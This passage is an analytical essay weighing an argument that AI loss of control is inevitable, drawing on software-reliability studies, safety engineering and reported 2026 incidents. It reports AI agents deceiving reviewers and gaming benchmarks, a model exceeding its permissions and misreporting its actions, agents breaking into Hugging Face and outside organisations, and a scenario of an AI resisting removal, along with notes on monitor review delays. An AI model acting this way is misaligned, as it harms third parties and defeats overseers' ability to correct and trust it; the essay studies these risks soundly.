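A failure that repeats doesn't necessarily come from a goal. A software bug may affect every copy of a system whenever the same conditions occur, and it could do a lot of damage that way, but it doesn't adapt when someone blocks it. Not every misaligned system has a stable goal, either. If the insecure-code model's goal is power in one answer and helping humanity in the next, it may be less able to carry out a long plan than a system with one stable bad goal.

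This distinction affects two premises of Stix and colleagues' argument. The first, that one malfunction is enough to cause loss of control, is more plausible for a capable system with a harmful aim, because such a system would work around the safeguards. The second, that no system is likely to complete its service period without a malfunction, is more plausible for random errors, which are common. Combining the frequency of random errors with the danger of harmful aims would be like treating everyday malfunctions as grave ones. Stix and colleagues also need to establish whether random errors can escalate into a catastrophe without any aim behind them.

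The flipped reward at OpenAI shows one way a malfunction can cause misalignment. A common kind of coding mistake gave a model a consistent, unwanted aim. If such mistakes can do this to more powerful systems, and developers don't catch the affected models before release, then the frequency of ordinary bugs is also evidence about misalignment. OpenAI's researchers caught their model when training finished, and its output was so bad that they could hardly have missed it. A model with a less obvious fault in its goals could be much harder to catch.

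## Whether either kind of failure can be eliminated

Premises 5 and 6 of the argument each address one kind of failure. Premise 5 is that researchers may not solve misalignment. Stix and colleagues list four approaches that might work, including Constitutional AI, in which a model learns from a written set of principles, but they think it is unclear whether any will be enough. They allow that people "may be able to assure that misalignment will not occur", and they put more weight on pure malfunctions.

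This concession is generous, because "solving misalignment" can mean finding a method that aligns a model, or it can mean that every system in use is aligned, no matter who built it or how often they have changed it. A completely safe world requires the second, which a method alone doesn't achieve.

### From one aligned model to every system

Misaligned AI systems could still be in use even if a company published a training method that reliably gave models the goals their developers intended. To prevent this, every other developer would have to adopt the method, including those who found it too expensive or too slow. Each would have to implement it without a mistake like the flipped sign in OpenAI's reward code, and apply it again after any further training that might change the model's goals. Some companies also publish their models' parameters, and anyone who downloads such a model can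 train the good behaviour out of it.

One model can also become several systems. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as two configurations of the same model. Fable 5.1 is for general use and has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in fields like biology and cybersecurity. A test of one configuration doesn't necessarily apply to the other, and customers connect both to tools that Anthropic may never have tried.

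### How far training has reduced misalignment

There is now quite strong evidence that training can reduce particular kinds of misalignment. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported that AI agents could do much of this work themselves. The agents, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, tried to correct ten known failures in smaller models, including deception, power seeking and sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth).

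Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a training method, train the model for about half an hour on one chip, receive its scores on three to five benchmarks and try again. It knew which benchmarks it had to improve but never saw the test questions, and it wasn't allowed to copy answers from a stronger model. Chen and colleagues measured success on each benchmark as the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

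Share of gap closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

A method that raised a score from 60% to 80% would therefore have closed half the gap.

All ten failures became less common. The improvement carried over to a benchmark unknown to the agents and to models up to 4.7 times as large. It also appeared in almost every comparison using Petri, an auditing tool that simulates adversarial situations to provoke bad behaviour. The agents' best methods beat the proposals of 28 experienced researchers on all seven failures the researchers worked on, though the researchers couldn't refine their ideas after a first attempt.

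None of this eliminates the failures. In two runs on sycophancy that Chen and colleagues used to test which parts of their set-up mattered, the complete set-up closed 23% and 29% of the gap. They also had Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 on all ten failures at once. After about 60 hours, that model scored 65% on the Petri audit, while the version Anthropic released, with its full alignment training, scored 72%. The audit is designed to provoke misbehaviour, so these scores don't measure how often it occurs in ordinary use, but even the released model was some way short of a perfect score.

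The study's limits matter more than its scores. The agents could only improve what a benchmark or an audit could measure, and Chen and colleagues point out that nobody has a benchmark for new or very rare failures. Some failures may appear only when an agent works for days, which makes them expensive to observe. Correcting one failure can also make another worse, so in the experiment with Opus 4.8 the researchers rejected any method that did this to a significant degree. They didn't test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks, as the improvements would need to if developers keep updating their models.

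However, some of these failures, such as sycophancy, are hardly grave enough to act as a catalyst, so the study doesn't show that grave misalignment would remain after training. It does show that training can greatly reduce failures researchers already know how to measure, though the worst failures might not be among them.

Alignment can also get worse from one version to the next. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and, in some tests, didn't accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond what it had permission to do without asking first.

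Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model with this regression was also better at complex tasks and less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is complete. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to get an agent to push through obstacles while staying within its permitted scope. If so, training that makes a model more persistent may also make it more willing to exceed its authority, so developers can't align it once and then keep adding ability.

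Encouragingly, OpenAI's tests detected the problem and the company acted on the result. For the world to be safe, every company would need to do this every time, and before a model has any significant access. A decision about public release may come too late. The OpenAI agent that recently got through a gap in the company's network restrictions did so during a training run.

Companies that do release their models call the remaining risk small but do not claim it is zero. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rates the model's alignment risk as "very low", though higher than for earlier Sonnet models. A month later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported no new worrying alignment properties. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, quotes Anthropic as rating that model's risk also very low, but higher than for models released before Claude Mythos Preview.

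It is also unclear how far these labels can be trusted. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a post on LessWrong, praises the card for being open about its limits but argues that it states some verdicts more confidently than its methods justify. The post doesn't claim that Opus 4.8 is unsafe. Even if every label were accurate, each would apply only to one company's model at one time.

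In Premise 5, Stix and colleagues claim only that researchers may not succeed, which is hard to dispute. If mild cases count, some system in use will almost certainly be misaligned. Serious cases are much harder to predict, because the best evidence so far comes from failures that people had already identified and could reproduce easily.

### Why software keeps some of its faults

Premise 6 is that an AI system is unlikely to complete its service period without a pure malfunction. One reason to believe this is that testing rarely finds every fault, even in short programs. In the 1980s, John Knight of the University of Virginia and Nancy Leveson of the University of California, Irvine, had 27 students independently write the same program, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile.

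In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson accepted programs of 327 to 1,004 lines only after each had passed 200 randomly generated tests. They then ran a million more tests on each program and found a total of 45 faults that the first tests had missed.

In one program, the student had forgotten to set a function's result on one path through it, so the function returned whatever was in that part of the computer's memory. This caused 607 failures in a million tests. If the 200 acceptance tests were of the same kind, a fault that rare had about an 89% chance of going undetected (0.999393^200). More tests would tend to find the common faults first and leave those that appear only in unusual circumstances, and larger software has many more such circumstances. Knight and Leveson note that many faults in large systems occur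 where components connect, which their small program could hardly show.

Such faults have arisen and persisted in a working AI service. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) reports that three separate bugs in the infrastructure that runs the models lowered the quality of Claude's answers in August and early September 2025.

The first bug appeared on 5 August and initially sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread traffic across servers, which unintentionally sent many more requests to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the bug affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Anthropic began investigating only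 in late August and deployed a fix on 4 September.

The second bug came from a faulty configuration on 25 August. It occasionally made the models produce very unlikely tokens, so an answer in English might contain a Thai word, or code might contain an obvious syntax error. Engineers reversed the change eight days later.

The third bug emerged because engineers had repaired something else. In December 2024, they noticed that Claude sometimes dropped the most probable next token, and they added a workaround. In August 2025, they removed it because they believed they had corrected the underlying cause. But the workaround had also been hiding a deeper bug in a fast approximate method for finding the most probable tokens. This bug came and went depending on which operations ran before or after it, and even on whether the engineers had their debugging tools switched on. They could not reproduce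 it on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there as a precaution.

Anthropic's usual tests missed all this, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Users complained, but at first their complaints looked like normal variation in feedback. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could examine.

Some of these difficulties are specific to learned systems. If an ordinary calculator gives two answers to the same sum, it is clearly broken. A language model normally chooses its words partly at random, so two different answers may both be fine, which makes faults harder to notice. Engineers also can't check a model's behaviour by reading its code, because nobody wrote that behaviour line by line. For example, a reviewer could not have found the "SolidGoldMagikarp" error by looking for a faulty instruction in the program, because there wasn't one. Learned systems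 have these faults from training in addition to the usual faults of the software around them.

The same model can also fail at different rates on different services. The routing bug affected at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service and less than 0.0004% on Google's, a far smaller share than on Anthropic's own service. A customer who tested Sonnet 4 on one service would have learned little about how often this bug occurred on another.

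These bugs made answers worse but did not come close to causing a loss of control, so they support premise 6 only if it covers everyday malfunctions. But they show that a fault can persist for weeks in a heavily used system even when its developer is trying to detect such faults. If Claude had been operating industrial machinery at the time, the wrong tokens could have appeared in its commands, and it might not have had a chance to recover from the first mistake.

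### The case for reliable software

One could reasonably argue that premise 6 is too pessimistic. Aircraft and railways have depended on software for decades, and some of that software has never had a known catastrophic failure. Engineers have kept many of these programs simple and given them one narrow job. They also use redundancy, with several components doing the same work so that one can fail harmlessly. Perhaps these methods could work for AI too.

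Knight and Leveson's experiment supports part of this argument. Six of the 27 programs never failed in a million tests, although the students spent an average of only about 48 hours on each program. Every test represented an unusual event on the radar. If such events occurred every ten minutes, a million of them would correspond to about 20 years of use.

AI systems can now write equally reliable programs. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 69 combinations of coding tool, model and programming language. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests, and 27 of those never failed in a million further tests. So the claim that all software fails eventually is too strong, at least for a small program with a precise specification.

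Such programs differ greatly from the AI systems in Stix and colleagues' argument. The experimenters could specify the correct output for any radar data, but nobody can list the correct actions for an AI agent that manages a company's finances. Simplicity is a good defence, but a simple, narrow system lacks the capability and broad access that Stix and colleagues assume.

Engineers could still keep the safeguards around a capable system simple. Knight and Leveson describe two examples from their time. On the Airbus A310, two separately written programs controlled the slats and flaps on the wings. If their outputs differed by too much, the system disconnected and the crew relied on backup procedures to fly and land safely. Swedish State Railways also used two programs in the Gothenburg area, and if the programs disagreed, the signals turned red.

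These designs depend on having something safe to do when the programs disagree. Trains can stop at a red signal, but the equivalent is less clear for an AI system halfway through reorganising a power grid, where stopping might cause a blackout. The designs also can't catch a mistake that both programs make, because the programs then agree.

Redundancy also makes it less clear what counts as a malfunction. If one of three programs gives a wrong answer and the other two outvote it, a component has failed but the system has worked as intended. Someone who argues that a safe world is possible could therefore accept that every component will fail at some point and still deny premise 6 for the whole system. This is probably the best reply to the premise, and whether it succeeds depends on how often the components fail together.

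### Redundancy and coincident failures

Suppose three programs each fail on one input in 1,000, and the system takes a majority vote. The vote goes wrong only if at least two programs fail on the same input. If their failures are independent, this happens on about three inputs in a million (3 × 0.001²), which makes the system more than 300 times as reliable as a single program. If all three programs fail on exactly the same inputs, the vote still goes wrong on one input in 1,000, so the two extra programs don't make the system any more reliable.

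Before the experiment, many engineers assumed that separately written programs would fail independently. Some argued that each program could be less reliable than usual because the vote would make up for it. To test whether the failures were independent, Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the project, then counted the tests on which more than one program failed.

There were 1,255 such tests. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have led to only about 126. In two of the tests, eight of the 27 programs failed at once. Attending the same university doesn't explain the students' shared faults, because all those that Knight and Leveson analysed involved programs from both universities.

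The students had found the same parts of the problem difficult and had made similar mistakes there. For example, the program had to determine whether three points lay on a straight line. One way to do this is to measure the angle at one point between the lines to the other two. The points are in line if the angle is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another only 37 times, but the first failed every time the second did. About half of all the faults Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs.

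Knight and Leveson had tested one small application, and they claimed only that redundancy might be less reliable than the theory predicted, not that it was useless. Supporters of the technique still attacked the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of these critics of misrepresenting it.

Coding agents produced much the same pattern four decades later. Ron and colleagues found 429 tests on which at least two programs failed, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Using different programming languages didn't prevent shared failures. Among the 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both failed at least once, 81 pairs failed on exactly the same inputs.

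Most of the failures came from one geometrical mistake. The programs had to find the smallest circle containing three points, but many calculated the circle passing through all three. For a long, flat triangle, the smallest circle has the longest side as its diameter, while the circle through all three corners can be much larger.

Voting still helped considerably. Ron and colleagues tried all 17,296 groups of three programs. On average, single programs failed 387 times and groups failed 131 times. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, but no group failed more than 419 times. In each of the three languages, there were also exactly 419 tests on which two or more programs failed, so voting seems to have removed the mistakes that only one program made and kept the ones that many shared.

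Making programs look different doesn't ensure that they fail differently. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) proposes measuring separately how differently programs are written and whether they fail on the same inputs. Measurement becomes much harder when failure rates must be extremely low. Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence at that level, and that the other arguments for it are too weak for it to be taken for granted.

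The same problem arises when one AI system checks another. In Chen and colleagues' study, Claude Opus 4.8 did the research, and other instances of the same model checked its code for forbidden shortcuts and later confirmed suspected cheating. They found cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. Most of these agents had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, but eight had tried to mislead the reviewer about a banned plan. If Claude Opus 4.8 tends to overlook some kind of cheating, every check could have missed it, and the true figure would be higher. A model from another company might do better, though it would probably have learned from much of the same text.

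Knight and Leveson suggested that software engineers should copy hardware designers, who look for ways components could fail together and then change the design to prevent them, rather than relying on chance to make the components fail differently. Even this doesn't always work. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because one mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system.

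For an AI agent that handles money, the equivalent might be a spending limit enforced by the bank. The limit does not depend on the agent's training, so there is little reason to expect both to fail at the same time. It would make a grave malfunction much less likely, but only for the kinds of harm that someone had thought to limit.

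## Whether a failure is needed, and whether one is enough

Better engineering can make malfunctions rarer, but how much this helps depends on how malfunctions relate to loss of control. Premise 1 of the argument is that people lose control only if something malfunctions, and Premise 2 is that one malfunction is enough in a state of vulnerability.

### Losing control with nothing broken

A driver who brakes on ice can lose control of a car that is working perfectly. Traditional safety analysis focuses on failed parts, so it handles such cases badly. Nancy Leveson, who ran the 27-program experiment with John Knight, later developed an alternative called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which treats safety as a problem of control.

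In STAMP, a controller's job is to keep a process within certain limits. It gives commands, receives feedback and uses its own model of the process to decide what to do next. An accident happens when the process leaves those limits, whether or not a part has broken. For example, a driver whose brakes work can still crash because they misjudged the road.

Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI*, apply this approach to systems that contain AI. They argue that such systems can create risk "even when every component is behaving exactly as intended". They also make a weaker claim, that an AI system can be dangerous while behaving exactly as its developers trained it. Only the stronger claim threatens premise 1, because a system can behave as trained and still be misaligned. For example, *The Loss of Control Playbook*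 would classify a coding agent that edits the tests instead of fixing the program as misaligned, even if its training rewarded this.

Barrett and colleagues offer a method for finding possible causes, not a record of accidents. They cover only the simple case of a single controller operating a process, and leave out groups of agents, systems that modify themselves, and alignment.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) examines in more detail how an AI company might lose control of its own coding agents. The researchers reconstructed a typical company from published safety policies, risk reports and similar documents. They say the company has lost control if people can no longer reliably restrict, check, reverse or halt what AI systems do to its code and infrastructure *in time* to prevent serious harm.

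A correct shutdown command can arrive too late. In the published descriptions that Carlucci and colleagues used, a person reviews a suspicious interaction about 30 minutes after it ends. An agent that acts every ten seconds can take 180 actions in that time. Even if the monitor flags the right case, the reviewer makes the right decision and the shutdown command works, the damage may already be done. The example still begins with an agent doing something dangerous, so it doesn't show that control can fail without any malfunction, but the malfunction alone doesn't explain the outcome.

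Carlucci and colleagues then used a method called FRAM (Functional Resonance Analysis Method) to ask whether ordinary work could weaken a company's safeguards with no component failing. They describe four ways this could happen:

- Staff grant exceptions to permissions, remove monitoring rules that never caught anything and keep the same review procedures while the number of code changes grows. Each decision is reasonable, but the checks all get looser together and eventually miss the same problems.
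- The company upgrades its model overnight, while its monitors are still tuned to the old one.
- Code and tests written by the agent accumulate until they become the standard for judging its later work, including any bias it has.
- A reviewer reads the agent's explanation before looking at the code, and then mostly checks that the code matches the explanation.

None of this requires a malfunction, but it leaves the company with weak safeguards, and something still has to go wrong before the company suffers serious harm. *The Loss of Control Playbook* would describe these as ways of drifting into a state of vulnerability. Carlucci and colleagues would say that the company has already lost control once it can't intervene in time. The disagreement is partly about whether control is lost when the company becomes unable to stop a failure, or only when a failure happens and the company can't stop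 it.

It is also unclear how often such drift occurs. Carlucci and colleagues had no access to companies' internal data and did not confirm that any of the four patterns happens in practice. They used language models to suggest some of the scenarios and patterns, and treat the results as candidates for companies to check. FRAM assumes that people and systems are doing their best under imperfect conditions, so it doesn't cover an agent trying to evade its monitors.

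Two hypothetical cases challenge premise 1 more directly. In the first, several banks tell their trading agents to sell whenever prices fall by a certain amount. Prices fall, and the agents' sales push them down further, which makes other agents sell. Each agent does what its bank wanted, but together they could cause billions of dollars of damage before anyone stops them. A defender of premise 1 could say that the market as a whole malfunctioned. But if "malfunction" covers any bad result of systems working together, premise 1 becomes true by definition and no longer helps engineers identify what they need to prevent.

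In the second case, a group builds and releases an AI system, intending that nobody, including the group, can ever stop it. Some of the literature that Barrett and colleagues review includes this kind of intentional loss of control. If the system does what the group wanted, it is neither misaligned nor malfunctioning by the definitions of Stix and colleagues. They mention misuse only as a possible cause of malfunction, but here the misuse succeeds without any malfunction.

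Premise 1 is therefore too strong if it covers every case. It is more reasonable as a claim about how accidents usually begin, since a disaster is much easier to imagine when a system does something nobody wanted.

### When people stop overseeing

People can also lose control by no longer trying to exercise it. Barrett and colleagues use the International AI Safety Report's distinction between active loss of control, in which an AI system undermines human control, and passive loss of control, in which people stop meaningfully overseeing AI systems.

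Suppose a government uses an AI system to recommend how to divide its budget. The system never malfunctions and its recommendations are good, so officials approve them with less and less scrutiny. After twenty years, nobody in the finance ministry remembers how to prepare a budget without the system. Officials can still legally reject its advice, but they have nothing workable to replace it with.

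*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes this process in general terms. People transfer important decisions to AI systems, gradually lose their own ability to influence events, and end up with no realistic way to regain it. If the loss becomes permanent, the paper calls it permanent human disempowerment and counts it as an existential outcome, even if humanity survives and stays prosperous. Delegation alone isn't enough, because the officials would still have meaningful control if they could switch to another system or train new budget experts.

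Chin and colleagues argue that people can lose control without any AI system gaining it. They define control as the ability to set and achieve goals, and disruption alone can take that ability away. They also think that control comes in levels. For example, the finance ministry might lose control of the details of the budget while voters still decide how much the government taxes and spends.

Stix and colleagues leave disempowerment out of their report because of its "uncertain nature", and list how to quantify it as a question for future research. It is difficult to include because their method measures harm in dollars, and a society that gradually hands its decisions to AI systems might get richer throughout, so the method would show no harm.

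Premise 1 therefore depends partly on what Stix and colleagues chose to study. Sudden, expensive disasters usually involve a failure, but gradual ones may not. Readers who care about disempowerment can count it as another way to lose control. Better alignment and more reliable software might even make it more likely, because people have less reason to supervise a system that keeps giving them good results.

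### Why premise 2 is true by definition

Stix and colleagues define a state of vulnerability as one in which a catalyst is sufficient. Premise 2 is part of that definition, so no evidence could refute it.

The same would be true if a doctor defined a "critical state" as one in which any infection is fatal. Testing whether infections kill patients in a critical state would be pointless, because a patient who recovered would, by definition, not have been in one. The doctor would need to ask instead whether any patients are ever in such a state, and how to tell.

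For AI, then, the question is whether society will ever be in a state where a malfunction is enough. Stix and colleagues argue that it probably will, because AI systems are becoming more capable and because economic and strategic pressure will lead people to give them more access. These are good reasons to expect that powerful systems will be able to do great damage. But safeguards can still stop most of such a system's errors, so one also has to show that the safeguards would fail.

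The comparison with a bomb makes it easy to overlook that failures differ in severity, because any spark that reaches gunpowder will set it off. An aeroplane is probably a better comparison. A broken reading light doesn't endanger the flight, the loss of one engine is usually survivable, and the loss of all engines may not be. Passengers are vulnerable to *some* failures, but it would be strange to say that any failure at all would cause a crash.

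The weaker version of premise 2, that a malfunction is sometimes enough, is quite believable for a system that controls important infrastructure. But anyone who uses this version in the argument has to specify which malfunctions are enough.

### Which malfunction would suffice

Sienicki and Sienicki break the path from an AI failure to a catastrophe into steps. The failure must have real effects, the effects must spread widely, and attempts to intervene must fail. For the outcome to be existential, humanity must also be unable to preserve or recover what it needs for a viable future. They argue that each step needs its own argument, because evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

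An AI system that helps to run a power grid might mistakenly order a large power station to disconnect. Other equipment might reject the command. If it doesn't, the rest of the grid may be able to make up the shortfall. If the grid can't, a blackout might spread to neighbouring regions, but operators could take over and restore power within hours. The mistake would be enough for bounded loss of control only if all these defences failed and the damage passed about $1.4 billion. The same mistake might be harmless on a mild evening but disastrous during a heatwave, when the grid has no spare capacity.

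Such a chain is more likely in the high-stakes settings that *The Loss of Control Playbook* describes. In one scenario it reviews, from an essay by Nidhi Kalra and Benjamin Boudreaux, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, and hospitals and ports slow to a crawl. People eventually take the affected systems offline while the AI resists removal. The AI in this scenario actively blocks attempts to intervene, whereas a random error would block them only by chance.

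Sienicki and Sienicki caution that blocking one step doesn't necessarily make people safe, because other routes may lead to the same outcome. The defences also depend on each other. If a blackout cuts off the telephones that operators need to coordinate repairs, the initial failure and the failed recovery have the same cause. Their account is conceptual and contains no estimates, so it helps identify what someone must show but doesn't settle how likely it is.

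### Perrow and his critics

Stix and colleagues cite the sociologist Charles Perrow for the idea that errors can escalate quickly. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Perrow argued that some technologies will eventually have serious accidents no matter how well people manage them. These technologies are *complex*, meaning their parts can affect each other in unexpected ways, and *tightly coupled*, meaning one event leads quickly to the next, leaving little time to step in.

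His best-known example was the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open, but an indicator led the operators to think it had closed. Other readings suggested that the reactor system had too much water, so they reduced the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. The individual problems were fairly ordinary, but together they produced a situation that the operators did not understand until it was too late.

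If Perrow is right, a malfunction can be dangerous without looking grave. This supports premise 2, since a small error in an AI system might set off a disaster if the surrounding system is complex and fast enough. However, in Perrow's accidents several failures combine, and none would have been enough alone. The catalyst might only be the last in a series of faults, most of which people had lived with for years. Perrow also warned that extra safety devices can make a system more complex and create new ways for it to fail, so adding safeguards may not contain every malfunction.

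Other researchers thought Perrow was too pessimistic. Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts studied organisations that run dangerous technology with very few serious accidents. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987), they described flight operations on US aircraft carriers, where jets take off and land on a crowded deck and the crew keeps changing. Crews train constantly and watch each other's work, and even junior members can stop a landing if they see something wrong. Small errors still happen, but someone usually catches them before they combine.

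This research shows that complexity and speed don't make frequent disasters inevitable, but it can't show that disasters can be avoided forever, which is the claim at issue here. Perrow thought such accidents would be rare, so a good record over some decades is consistent with his view. Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) using the history of US nuclear weapons. As the optimists would predict, there had been no accidental nuclear war, but he found many more close calls than he expected and concluded that Perrow's theory explained them better.

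It is also uncertain whether AI companies could copy aircraft carrier crews. A crew can practise the same landing thousands of times, but a company that replaces its model every few months gets a system whose characteristic mistakes nobody has seen yet. This is the second of the four problems that Carlucci and colleagues describe. But AI companies can test software thousands of times in simulation and undo many changes, which a crew cannot do with a jet that has missed the deck.

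The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more optimistic about AI in particular. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect AI to transform society over decades, because organisations adopt new technology slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They think people can keep control with methods already used in other fields, such as audits, monitoring and fail-safes. They also put great weight on resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage and recover when prevention fails.

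This directly challenges the idea that a state of vulnerability is likely. If adoption is slow, people have time to find errors while the consequences are still small. Even a grave error may not spread far enough to count as loss of control if society is resilient.

Narayanan and Kapoor's case seems stronger for power grids and hospitals than for AI companies. Those companies have adopted AI quickly, and Pistillo and colleagues reported that staff there review only a tiny share of agents' work. Resilience can keep a failure below the $1.4 billion threshold or help people recover from a larger one, but after a larger failure the world would no longer be completely safe. Narayanan and Kapoor don't promise that disasters will never happen, so one can accept their whole programme and still agree with Stix and colleagues that "never" is too much to expect.

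### An experiment with missing rules

*The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026), from Tencent's Zhuque Lab, provides some evidence on how failures and opportunities combine. The researchers gave AI agents ordinary office and engineering tasks in a simulated environment. In one task, an agent had to prepare to restore an earlier version of a company's software and then wait for a manager's approval.

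Agents that work on long tasks accumulate more text than they can process at once, so the software around them replaces older text with a summary. A summary might keep the goal (restore the service) but omit a restriction (wait for approval). Ying and colleagues removed such restrictions from some agents' summaries. They also varied whether the agent was able to break the rules and whether it was under pressure, such as a deadline. The agent could always complete the task without breaking the rules.

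The researchers ran 1,200 trials with five models in six kinds of work. Each figure in the table comes from 300 trials and shows how often the agent took an unauthorised action that had an observable effect.

| What the agent could see | No forbidden action available | Forbidden action available |
|---|---|---|
| All the rules | 0% | 9.33% |
| A summary without key restrictions | 0% | 55% |

The zeros in the middle column are expected, because an agent can't take an action that the environment doesn't offer. Comparing 9.33% with 55% is more informative. Pressure had a smaller effect. When the restrictions were missing and the forbidden action was available, it raised the rate of rule-breaking from 49.3% to 60.7%, and one of the five models broke the rules slightly less often under pressure.

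Ying and colleagues then tried the most dangerous combination in ten further kinds of work, and agents broke the rules in 62% of 250 trials. The rate ranged from 30% to 92% across models. When the researchers repeated these trials with the restrictions restored, the agents committed no violations. Summarising was harmless in itself. In the four kinds of work with the highest rates, agents whose summaries kept the restrictions never broke them, while agents whose summaries omitted the restrictions broke them in 87% of trials.

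The experiment is structured roughly like the argument in *The Loss of Control Playbook*. The available action resembles a state of vulnerability, and the lost restriction resembles a catalyst. Even with both, agents stayed within the rules in 38% of the 250 trials, so the combination made a violation likely but not certain. In the first set of trials, agents sometimes broke rules they could see, so losing the restriction wasn't necessary for a violation.

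It is also a good example of the kind of failure that STAMP describes. The agent pursued the goal its operator had set, and the software shortened the text as intended, but together they lost the instruction that made the task safe. Anyone who examined only the agent's goals would have found nothing wrong, although one could call the omission a pure malfunction of the summarising software.

The researchers removed the agents' restrictions on purpose, so these results don't show how often agents lose them in practice. Ying and colleagues also use "loss of control" for any unauthorised action that changes something outside the agent, such as deleting emails, moving a meeting or refunding a customer. In real life, most of these would be deviations at worst, so the results don't show loss of control in the sense that matters for a completely safe world. A more serious case would require an agent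 with the authority to take an action whose effects spread, and people who didn't notice in time.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents caused damage outside the company running them. Agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that nobody had authorised. About 700 of them joined the attack.

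The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI discovered only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, and then moved to contain them. It later paused part of its training for two weeks. People were therefore able to stop the agents once they knew what was happening, but the agents' own developer took nine days from the start of the attack to find out.

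Under the scheme in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, the incident is probably a deviation, although a much more alarming one than a wiped database. To count as bounded loss of control, it would have had to cause about $1.4 billion of damage, an enormous sum for a three-day intrusion at one company. The numbers of agents and messages show the size of the operation, not the harm it did. The slow discovery does suggest bounded loss of control, since bounded events are supposed to be hard to contain. This is one of the awkward cases where an event's persistence and the damage it caused may put it in different categories. Pistillo and colleagues labelled the year's incidents bounded loss of control, which fits what these agents could have done more closely than what they did.

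Other incidents fit the same pattern. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reports that three Anthropic models broke into real organisations during evaluations that staff had set up incorrectly, some of them dating back to April. Anthropic disclosed the breaches at the end of July. A malicious software package from one of the models ran on 15 systems. The models' behaviour turned the staff's set-up mistake into damage.

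At Hugging Face, something clearly went wrong with the agents. METR thought their main motive was to understand how the evaluation scored them, which OpenAI did not want them to pursue on another company's systems. They also had, or obtained, the access they needed to do harm. So a catalyst of some kind was present in a dangerous situation, and the outcome still seems to have stayed below the threshold for loss of control.

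This incident can't refute premise 2, because Stix and colleagues could say that society was not yet in a state of vulnerability. They could say the same about any incident that people contained. It does show that a serious malfunction involving hundreds of capable agents wasn't enough in this case. It also shows that an AI company's barriers can fail without the company noticing, so the outcome may have depended more on what the agents were trying to do than on anyone's ability to stop them quickly.

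### Whether society is already vulnerable

In their 2025 report, Stix and colleagues read the International AI Safety Report as reflecting an expert consensus that AI systems were not yet capable enough to cause loss of control. The 2026 edition, published in February, similarly concluded that current systems lacked the necessary capabilities but were improving in relevant areas such as working autonomously. If this was right, society was not in a state of vulnerability at the start of 2026, because such a state requires capability as well as access.

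That judgement predates the break-in at Hugging Face and the models that companies have released since. It also defines loss of control as cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Bounded loss of control can be much less severe. An AI system that stole $2 billion before its developer shut it down would pass the threshold in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, even if shutting it down took only an afternoon. Society could therefore already be vulnerable to an event of that size, even if the Safety Report was correct that no existing system could escape human control for good.

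## The arithmetic of never failing

An AI system that almost certainly won't cause loss of control this year may still be likely to do so at some point in the next thousand years. A thousand such systems could carry the same total risk in a single year. The size of the yearly risk determines how fast the total grows, but in the long run it matters more whether the yearly risk shrinks and whether systems tend to fail together. Nobody has measured these things for grave AI failures, so figures without a named source are illustrations, not estimates.

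### Multiplying small risks

The hazard in a given year is the probability that a first failure occurs in that year, provided none has occurred before. If the hazard is h, the chance of getting through the year is 1 − h. To get through two years, people have to get through the first and then the second, so the two chances multiply. Over n years:

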